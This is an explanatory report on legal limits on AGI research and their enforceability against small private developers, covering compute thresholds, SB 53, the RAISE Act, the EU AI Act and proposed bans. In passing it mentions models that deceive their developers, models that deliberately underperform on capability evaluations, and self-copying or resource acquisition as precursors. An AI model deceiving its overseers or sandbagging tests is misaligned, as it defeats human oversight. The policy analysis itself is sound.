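# Legal limits on AGI research and whether they can be enforced against small private developers

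## Background: AGI research, small developers and what enforcement requires

Legal limits on AGI research forbid or restrict work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Some proposed rules would cap the amount of computation used to produce a model, while others would outlaw certain kinds of research at any scale. Public debate mostly concerns a few very large companies, which governments can easily find. A thirty-person startup is harder to track, and a group that keeps its work secret is harder still. Whether a government can enforce the rules against such groups depends first on what they need to do the work and how much of it an outsider can see.

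### Making a model, and the traces it leaves

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. To train a model, the developer starts with random weights and runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through it in batches. After each batch, a procedure adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions slightly. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips connected in a cluster. The developer then tunes the model on smaller, more carefully chosen data, or by rewarding it for completing tasks, so that it can answer questions or write software. Running the finished model is called inference.

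Engineers measure the work of training in FLOP, one FLOP being a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication. The total is simple to estimate:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Nvidia's H100, the chip that policy researchers use as a yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Eight of them running at 40 per cent of that speed perform 10^21 operations in three to four days. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, two well-known models, came from work that used less than eight H100s' worth of capacity, or around 10^21 FLOP. Few households own that much, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. However, many ideas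 that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher who wants to know which will work at scale needs more chips and becomes easier to notice.

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of only a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the leading openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model is therefore easiest to detect during training and very hard to detect afterwards.

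Scher considers chips and data centres the only input to AI development with a notable physical footprint, so the other inputs are harder to detect. Data and methods are information and can be shared as easily as any other file, although researchers tend to write down their ideas and experimental results, which a search can find. Researchers themselves are fairly scarce. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall figure for those relevant to frontier development, and Barnett suggests that a secret programme might have trouble hiring the best of them without anyone noticing. Secret programmes become harder to detect this way as AI systems take over more of the research, because running more copies of a model doesn't cause the resignations and gaps in publication that can reveal hiring.

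### What a law could forbid

Definitions of AGI vary. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) require performance at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including ones new to the system. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) require only the ability to reason across a wide range of domains, and they point out that a system can be general without being very sophisticated. A statute that used the second definition could therefore cover a simple system built by a hobbyist. Some legislators have instead targeted artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. For example, two members of the US Congress introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026.

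Whatever its target, a law can restrict any of several acts. A research rule forbids a kind of inquiry, such as testing new training methods, at any scale. A training rule forbids training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. A possession rule would make it an offence to hold the weights of a particular model. Release rules cover publishing or selling a model, and use rules cover what people do with it when they run it.

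Barnett's plan for restraining AI combines the first two and shows why neither would last without the other. Governments would prohibit training runs above a threshold and gather all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, while people could go on using existing models. But as methods improve, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to the estimates Barnett collects. Over two years that is a 9-fold to 3,600-fold reduction, so a threshold that was safe when the legislature set it would no longer be safe. The plan therefore also restricts research, largely to protect the restriction on training.

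Barnett is least hopeful about controlling possession of dangerous models. Once someone has trained one, it may be infeasible to prove to anyone else that every copy is gone, and an authority would then have to watch even small clusters that could run it. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and write in support of an international agreement to halt the most advanced development. That is a reason to discount their optimism about verification somewhat, but probably not their admissions of its limits.

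### Who the small developers are

For legal purposes, a small private developer is a company, nonprofit or group outside government that falls below the revenue or training-compute thresholds at which present laws impose their main duties. Such a developer can still be well funded. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes a laboratory with no product that raised $1 billion in nine months at a valuation of $6 billion. The venture firm Leonis Capital counts 119 "neolabs", young companies that put research before products, and puts investment in them since 2024 at $94.3 billion, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese article on how investors price such firms. That averages nearly $800 million each, though a few very large rounds must pull the average up. Most have no revenue yet. They spend the money on computing and researchers' pay, the two things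 frontier research needs.

Small developers differ a good deal in how they stand towards the law, and three kinds are worth keeping apart.

The first is a startup that operates openly and has investors. Discovery Loop, which the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean founded with other senior Google staff, raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round and has hired 43 people, according to *Startups* on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. Such a company is easy to find, and it has a payroll, lawyers and backers who would lose a great deal if a court shut it down.

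A firm that moves abroad may be just as open about its work as one that stays, and may have the same kind of backers. But it does the restricted part of that work in a country that permits it, perhaps with many of the same staff.

The hidden group is about twenty people who deliberately conceal their work from the authorities. It differs from a startup in "stealth mode", which keeps quiet for commercial reasons. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that First Person Labs, a company working on personalised AI, emerged from stealth seven months after its founding. Commercial silence of that kind is common and usually lawful, but it makes an investigator's job harder because an innocent firm and a guilty one may look much alike from outside for some months. Scher's list of likely violators includes rogue academics and poorly resourced researchers,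 some of them with ideological motives. Scher expects any progress they make to be slow or to come from an entirely new approach to AI.

### Earlier attempts to count AGI projects

Nobody knows how many hidden groups exist, but two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, suggest how easily an outside observer can miss even projects that are not hiding. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, identified 45 active projects, most of them academic or corporate. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 projects in 37 countries, 39 of them based at least partly in private corporations. Most were small or medium-sized. Their scale counted a project with 15 to 30 full-time staff as medium, so a group of twenty would not have been unusually large or small.

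Most of the apparent growth came from a wider search. Fitzgerald and colleagues had begun to search Crunchbase, a database of startups, and GitHub, where programmers share code, and to take suggestions from readers. With the old methods they would have found 13 new projects instead of 39, for a total of 46. They also revised the 2017 figure from 45 to 70, so the first survey had missed more than a third of the projects they could now date to that year.

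Six of the projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues added had been active in 2017 but had no public presence then. Some may have been in stealth mode, and others may have been slow to put up a website. The researchers infer that perhaps another six were out of sight in 2020. This is a reasonable estimate for firms that plan to reveal themselves eventually, but it can't cover groups that intend to stay hidden, because it is based only on projects that later surfaced. The researchers also relied on open sources and searched mainly in English, and they call their total a lower bound.

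The surveys no longer describe today's field. Many of the 72 projects were building cognitive architectures or models of the brain, not the large trained networks that now lead. OpenAI and DeepMind were already among the four largest projects, with two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne. The largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest, and Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that regulators might do best to concentrate on the large ones. Lawmakers have since taken much the same approach, which is why how to regulate the small ones remains an open question.

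### Where the enforcement worry comes from

Doubts that law can control AI research predate the current generation of models. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) set out the standard legal version of these doubts by comparing AI with the major public hazards of the twentieth century. Nuclear and chemical plants needed expensive buildings and on-site workers, so regulators could easily establish who was creating the risk and where. Scherer argued that AI research is harder to regulate because it can be discreet, requiring little visible infrastructure; diffuse, with contributors in different countries and no contracts between them; discrete, with separate people designing the parts at different times and no plan to combine them; and opaque, since outsiders may be unable to work out what a finished system does.

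Scherer's example of the second and third features was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. By April 2015 its users had made more than 18,000 changes to it, and on one day that month nine people in at least four countries made 19. None of them could know who would later use the code or what they would build with it. Scherer added that because infrastructure was cheap, even large firms could move their work offshore if rules at home became too intrusive.

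These problems affect regulation that applies before harm occurs. Lawyers often rely on liability afterwards instead, but Scherer doubted that this would be adequate for a system capable of catastrophe. That doubt applies especially to AGI, because damages are of little use if the harm cannot be repaired.

He did not conclude that regulation was hopeless. He expected large, visible corporations to lead the field because of their money and staff, especially if computing power turned out to be crucial. He has been right about this, as frontier training now happens on an industrial scale, not in the garages and dormitories of his more alarming passages. But his argument only covers who gets there first. A lasting ban would also have to deal with small groups that follow some years later, using better methods and cheaper chips.

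Sotala and Yampolskiy collected proposals for restricting AGI research. Some writers wanted boards to review research projects, with powers ranging from supervision to an outright ban. One proposed a treaty under which states would regulate or suspend research once experts agreed there was reasonable concern. Others wanted to outlaw AGI or to restrict hardware, arguing that advanced chips come from a few expensive factories that no one could build in secret. The objections they reported have changed little since: a ban in one country may send the work to another, there is no agreed line between AGI and narrower AI, and developers who think the danger is exaggerated may follow a rule's wording but ignore its purpose.

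Several writers cited by Sotala and Yampolskiy held that a state or company could hide AGI development far more easily than a nuclear weapons programme. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less pessimistic, arguing that cutting-edge research tends to need major investment, which fairly modest surveillance might detect. They favoured regulation, though they admitted that its best form was unclear. They rejected giving up the technology as unworkable, since no society had ever permanently renounced anything so general and so useful.

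Much of this old disagreement depends on the minimum computing, money and skill needed to build a dangerous system, which neither side could measure at the time. Small developers are a minor problem if that minimum is high, but if it is low and falling, the law has to reach a great many people.

### Five conditions of enforcement

A legal limit can stop a particular developer only if five conditions all hold. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third of cases.

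1. The rule reaches the developer. A threshold may leave a small firm outside the law entirely, and a national statute may lose its grip on a company whose staff and chips have gone abroad.

2. The law defines the forbidden act. The developer has to be able to tell beforehand which experiments are criminal, and a court has to be able to tell afterwards. Research rules are the hardest to draft in this respect, because the same experiment can serve an innocent purpose.

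3. Someone notices the breach. With the open startup this may take no more than an inspection or an unhappy employee. With the hidden group it is most of the problem.

4. The authority may act on what it knows. Suspicion is not a warrant, and an official who can demand documents may still lack the power to halt a training run. Timing matters here more than in most areas of law, since an order that arrives after the weights exist has to contend with every copy of them.

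5. The penalty matters to the developer. A fine set as a share of revenue is nothing to a company that has none, however many billions its investors think it is worth. The prospect of prison is another matter for the founders, unless they believe that they will never be caught or that the work is worth it.

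## Which developers present laws cover, and who falls below their thresholds

No law in force in the United States or the European Union forbids AGI research. The statutes that come closest require developers of the largest models to publish safety documents and report accidents. These statutes identify developers by training compute, revenue or both, and a developer below either threshold may have very few obligations, depending on how the statute defines its terms.

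### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public collection of AI laws. The act defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

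Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. A frontier developer with less revenue has much lighter duties. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a short report giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and intended uses, and similar facts. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

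The Act does little to enforce even these duties. Its penalty clause, which allows up to $1 million per violation, applies only to a "large frontier developer". A startup that trains a model above 10^26 operations and then hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the Act. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue and ask a court for an injunction. SB 53 also leaves existing remedies in place, so the Attorney General could perhaps enforce these duties indirectly, through California's general statute against unlawful business practices.

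The law requires even less of a laboratory with no product. A developer must file the short report only when it releases a model, and sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as release. Only large developers must report on internal use. The San Francisco laboratory that raised $1 billion with a couple of dozen staff could therefore train a model above the compute line and use it in-house for research, and its only duties to the state would be to report incidents, make honest statements and treat its safety staff fairly. Theft of the weights or loss of control over the model counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, though loss of control also counts if the model has deceived its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

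A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, so a large company can't get under the revenue threshold by moving its frontier work into a small subsidiary it controls. Whether someone is a frontier developer depends on the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". On the most natural reading, a startup that downloads somebody else's huge model and gives it a modest amount of further training does not have to count the computing power used to train the original.

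### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As first passed, it would have covered some developers that California's law does not, because it defined large developers by their spending on computing. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the threshold was $100 million in total compute costs for training frontier models, with an exemption for universities doing academic research. A laboratory with enough investment could have met that threshold without having any customers. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the legislature then replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A new state office will administer the Act, and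 Davis Polk, another law firm, describes both the office's enforcement powers and the Attorney General's as directed at large frontier developers.

Illinois has passed a law broadly similar to California's and New York's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The California and New York laws leave it to developers to notice that they are covered. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that both laws put duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier, failed California bill, would also have put duties on the companies that supply the computing.

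The EU's AI Act reaches much smaller companies because it has no revenue threshold for developers of general-purpose models. Anyone who puts such a model on the Union's market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open models are exempt from some of these duties. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer, whether an unprofitable startup or Google, must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP for other reasons, such as its abilities or its number of users.

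Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even a startup with no turnover could therefore be fined up to €15 million, enough to hurt most startups.

But the Act excludes models developed solely for scientific research, and separately excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A group in Munich that trained a very capable model and never offered it to anyone would be largely outside the Act, however much compute it used. American state law mostly exempts small developers because they earn too little. A laboratory devoted to AGI research may be exempt under European law as well, because it sells nothing.

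### Federal proposals and pre-emption

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and no one could deploy such a model without complying. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill has no revenue threshold, so it would treat startups and large companies alike if they trained models above that size. It would regulate deployment much more tightly than the state laws do, but it would not restrict research by developers that stay below 10^26 operations. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress begins on January 3.

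The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). All six are large companies, and the accord does not bind developers that have not joined it.

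Federal law could also override the state rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The latest attempt is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that has not been formally introduced. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that it would set up a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. For now the state laws stand, though SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If the draft passed as written, a small developer's duties would depend almost entirely on the thresholds Congress set.

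### The case for leaving small firms out

Legislators exempt small firms for several reasons, and some are better than others.

Compliance has fixed costs. A company with thousands of employees can hire a team to write risk assessments, while a company with twenty would have to reassign researchers. Rules that only large firms can afford to follow may also protect those firms from competition. These concerns influenced California legislators. The State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists several business groups that opposed the bill or its wording at the time. As the bill moved through the legislature, its sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

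This is a fair argument against requiring heavy audits of a real startup. It is much weaker against the duties SB 53 imposes on smaller frontier developers, since a company that can pay for a 10^26-operation training run can also report incidents. Revenue is also a poor measure of ability to pay in an industry where firms with no sales can raise $1 billion.

Another reason is that danger comes with scale. If only the biggest training runs produce models with dangerous abilities, a regulator that watches those runs will see the danger first. The legislature relied on this reasoning when it said it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Like Scherer's, the argument is sound about who will develop dangerous abilities first, but it will not hold indefinitely. The legislature acknowledged this in another finding in the same Act,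 which says that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

SB 53 also has a limited purpose, and the exemption suits it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents the Act as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for use in later policy. The Act builds on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academic experts prepared for the governor. A few big companies hold most of the evidence, so the law can exempt everyone else and still collect most of it. The same exemptions would greatly weaken a ban on a type of research, because researchers who wanted to continue could legally do so at an exempt company.

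California's government now seems less attached to the exemption. In November 2026, the Governor recommended mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, along with state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Legislators introduced a batch of bills in December. In *RTFB*, a commentary on two of them, Mowshowitz (2026) describes AB 1 as a stronger version of SB 53. He describes SB 27 as far more aggressive, with limits on the share of computing that developers may devote to AI research. Neither the recommendations nor the bills are law yet.

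### Counting and pricing training compute

Since so much depends on 10^25 and 10^26, it helps to know what those numbers cost. Engineers can estimate a model's training compute from its design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the model's weights, and a token is a fragment of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Predicting the next token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

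Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It was one of the strongest open models when it came out at the end of 2024, and it would have fallen below both thresholds.

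An H100 running at 40% of 10^15 operations a second performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. Dividing a threshold by that figure gives the chip-hours needed to reach it. The costs below assume a rent of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, roughly what specialist cloud companies charged in 2025.

| Training compute | H100-hours | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.7 million | 290 | $1.4–2.1 million |
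| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 2,900 | $14–21 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 29,000 | $140–210 million |

Rental prices change with supply and demand, and each extra dollar per GPU-hour adds about $70 million to the cost in the bottom row. A developer that can train with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones reaches 10^26 operations for perhaps half the money, because an H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers and SB 53 counts operations the same way in both formats.

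DeepSeek's published accounts suggest that the estimates are about right. The company reported that V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and it priced those hours at $5.6 million. The table's method predicts 2.3 million hours. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reported that Anthropic told him in March 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes his note. That cost fits a figure somewhat above 10^25.

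These prices cover only the computing for one successful run. Failed runs, preliminary experiments, data and salaries can together easily cost more than that. Even so, the San Francisco laboratory's $1 billion would rent enough computing for about five to seven runs at the Californian threshold. A draft international agreement to restrict AI development sets two lower limits, 10^22 and 10^24. The computing for a run at 10^24 costs less than many houses in San Francisco.

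### How a fixed threshold loses reach

A threshold written into a statute stays fixed while methods improve. At the slow end of Barnett's range of 3-fold to 60-fold improvement a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in a little over four. At the fast end, it would take 10^25 in seven months and 10^24 in under fourteen. At 10^24 FLOP, training would cost about $2 million at today's prices, down from $200 million, and no law discussed so far would treat the model as a frontier model or presume that it posed systemic risk.

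The range is so wide partly because researchers measure different things. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) looked at how well models predict text and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, a reduction of a bit less than 3-fold a year. Estimates based on what finished models can do tend to be higher because they also include improvements in data and in training after the first stage.

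A small developer may not get the full benefit of either figure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested many of the improvements made since 2012 in small experiments and could account for only a small part of the supposed gain. Most of the rest came from changes whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, mainly the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If this pattern holds for newer methods, progress at small scale has been considerably slower than the headline numbers suggest. The leading companies also keep their best methods secret, at least for a while.

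Training that follows pretraining, the first stage, also weakens thresholds. It includes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives scores from an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. OpenAI's later o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

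SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations includes the computing used for reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid it simply by shifting work there from pretraining. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more capability than one used for pretraining. If so, a model trained with 10^26 operations is stronger now than it would have been when legislators chose the threshold.

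Distillation is harder to deal with, because a small model trained on a large one's outputs picks up much of its skill for a fraction of the computing. The original RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. At the rents above, that buys around 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the main threshold. As JD Supra notes, California's law contains no explicit provision on distilled models, and New York's amendment moved its Act closer to California's.

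None of these laws sets a threshold for inference. A model can often solve harder problems if its user lets it work for longer or runs many copies and keeps the best answer. Someone with a large budget for running a model below the threshold may get results that used to require a model above it.

### What Anthropic's disclosure means for SB 53

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in an unusually detailed disclosure in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. This matters because SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning compute.

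A model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, however capable it is. Most of the models that Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies, released in 2026 were therefore outside the definition. The Act did not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it released them, and it encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models.

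Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer. A company becomes a frontier developer by completing, or even starting, a single training run above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models to have used more compute. But the duties also depend on the model, so Anthropic's risk plan has to cover its frontier models and can leave out the rest.

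The effect is greater for a smaller company, because a developer that has never started a training run above the threshold is not a frontier developer. If a startup matched the best Claude model below the threshold using a similar amount of computing, it would have no duties under SB 53, not even the duty to protect staff who report dangers. Its revenue would make no difference, since only a frontier developer can count as a large frontier developer.

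Many startups may still be unable to do this. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. A run at 10^26 FLOP would account for about 2% of that. Much of the rest presumably went on serving customers and on the experiments from which Anthropic learned to train so efficiently. A rival without those results would need more compute to train the same model. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. However, methods spread through publications and departing staff, and a newcomer who learns them that way has to pay only for the run.

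By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions so that "frontier model" keeps applying to models at the frontier. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. Any change would require the legislature to act. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would probably bring in many of the models the law now misses, but it would also cover a lot of other companies.

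Outsiders currently find it hard to check which models the law covers. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models had typically been too high, so people who relied on them would have believed that the law covered models it did not. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies should publish the training compute of every model. They already know the figure, and having to disclose it would cost a small firm almost nothing.

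### Thresholds as a first filter, and the alternatives

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the use of compute thresholds, though they accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They argue that compute tends to rise with capability and is cheap to measure, that developers can estimate it before training begins, and that outsiders can in principle verify it. They conclude that regulators should use a threshold as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not as the sole basis for deciding what precautions a developer must take.

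Kaplan's disclosure is a problem for the current level of the threshold more than for the idea of having one. If crossing the threshold only means filling in a form and perhaps undergoing a test, a legislature can set it low and accept that it will cover many harmless models. The legislature has much less freedom if crossing the threshold is a crime, because a low threshold would criminalize people whose models pose no danger, and a high one would permit the work that the law is supposed to stop.

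A low threshold also gives regulators more models to examine each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. They expect the number added to grow each year. A regulator with enough staff could handle that many models. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that forecasts based on public compute estimates may be too high.

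Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. That would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which is convenient for an agency with a fixed budget. But the threshold rises as the largest runs grow, so a small developer can fall below it even as its models become more capable.

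Legislators could base the law on tests of capability, which is what they care about. An evaluator would check whether a model can, for example, carry out a cyberattack or do the work of an AI researcher, and the law would apply to any model that passed, whoever made it and however little it cost to make. But a full test needs a trained model, so it comes too late for a rule meant to prevent that model's creation. Evaluators can also underestimate a model if they don't know how to get the best out of it, or if it deliberately performs below its ability. They also need someone to give them the model to test.

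Financial criteria can identify some developers early. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists several alongside a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, including more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than $500 million a year spent on AI research. It combines these with a separate test of what the company's systems can do. Discovery Loop, which raised $1.2 billion in its first round, would meet the first financial criterion before selling anything. Such criteria suit a startup that operates openly, because its investors know how much they put in. They don't catch low-budget projects, and they become less useful as the cost of a given capability falls.

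The newest candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers commit to common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing. A startup that trained ten times as efficiently would reach the limit with a tenth of the compute, so better methods would not make the limit less effective, as they do with a compute threshold.

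Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but found three faults in it. First, loss does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a developer can easily raise a model's loss without making it less capable. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

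In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) illustrate the second fault with a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still score badly at predicting ordinary text. They think a limit on loss would do some good as one measure among several, but that other ways of slowing development would do more. Pachocki was writing about leading laboratories that would adopt the limits voluntarily. To enforce a limit on a small developer, an authority would need to know that the training run was taking place, obtain the partly trained model, and have an agreed body of text on which to test it.

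## How a ban on AGI research would define what is forbidden

A criminal ban on AGI research must define what it covers more precisely than a reporting rule does. Existing proposals define the forbidden work by what a system can do, how much computation went into training it, the kind of research involved, or what the developers were trying to achieve.

### Four tests and what officials would have to measure

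| Test | What an official measures | When the answer is available | What it wrongly catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Results on tests of the finished system | After training, sometimes long after | Modest systems with one listed skill | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Training size | Number of chips, their speed and running time | Before the run, if the developer reports its plans | Large models for narrow uses, such as weather forecasting | Efficient methods, and gains made after training |
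| Kind of research | Code, experiments and results | Before the work starts, if the developer describes it honestly | Safety and applied work that uses the same methods | Forbidden work under another name, and accidental discoveries |
| Purpose | Plans, messages and pitches to investors | Before the work starts, if someone wrote the plans down | Startups that exaggerate | Groups that keep their aims to themselves, and people who have no such aim |

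Most supporters of a ban care about capability, but they sometimes define it in terms that a court could hardly use. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticises proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction, arguing that such a rule cannot apply until it is too late. This is slightly overstated, since courts do punish people for creating a risk before anyone gets hurt. But the prosecution would have to prove the risk, and experts disagree widely about how dangerous AGI would be.

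One lawyer wants legislators to ban specific precursors to AGI, such as a system's ability to copy itself or acquire resources without help, and to hold developers liable regardless of intent. The proposal follows arms control, which uses thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. AI capabilities are harder to measure. Anyone with the right equipment can weigh plutonium before it goes into a bomb, but a model's capacity for deception can be measured only after training, and the result depends on the test.

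A purpose test can apply earliest, before a group has rented any chips, but it is also the easiest to satisfy on paper. Several leading companies openly say that they want to build AI that surpasses people, and under a ban based on purpose they would quickly remove that statement from their websites.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) defines what it forbids mainly by capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on September 23, 2026. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

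The Sanders bill defines superintelligence in two ways, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*. A system qualifies if it beats people at most kinds of cognitive work, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. The first definition is broader than the usual one, which requires a system to be far better than people at nearly everything. A system slightly better than people at 60% of cognitive tasks would arguably qualify.

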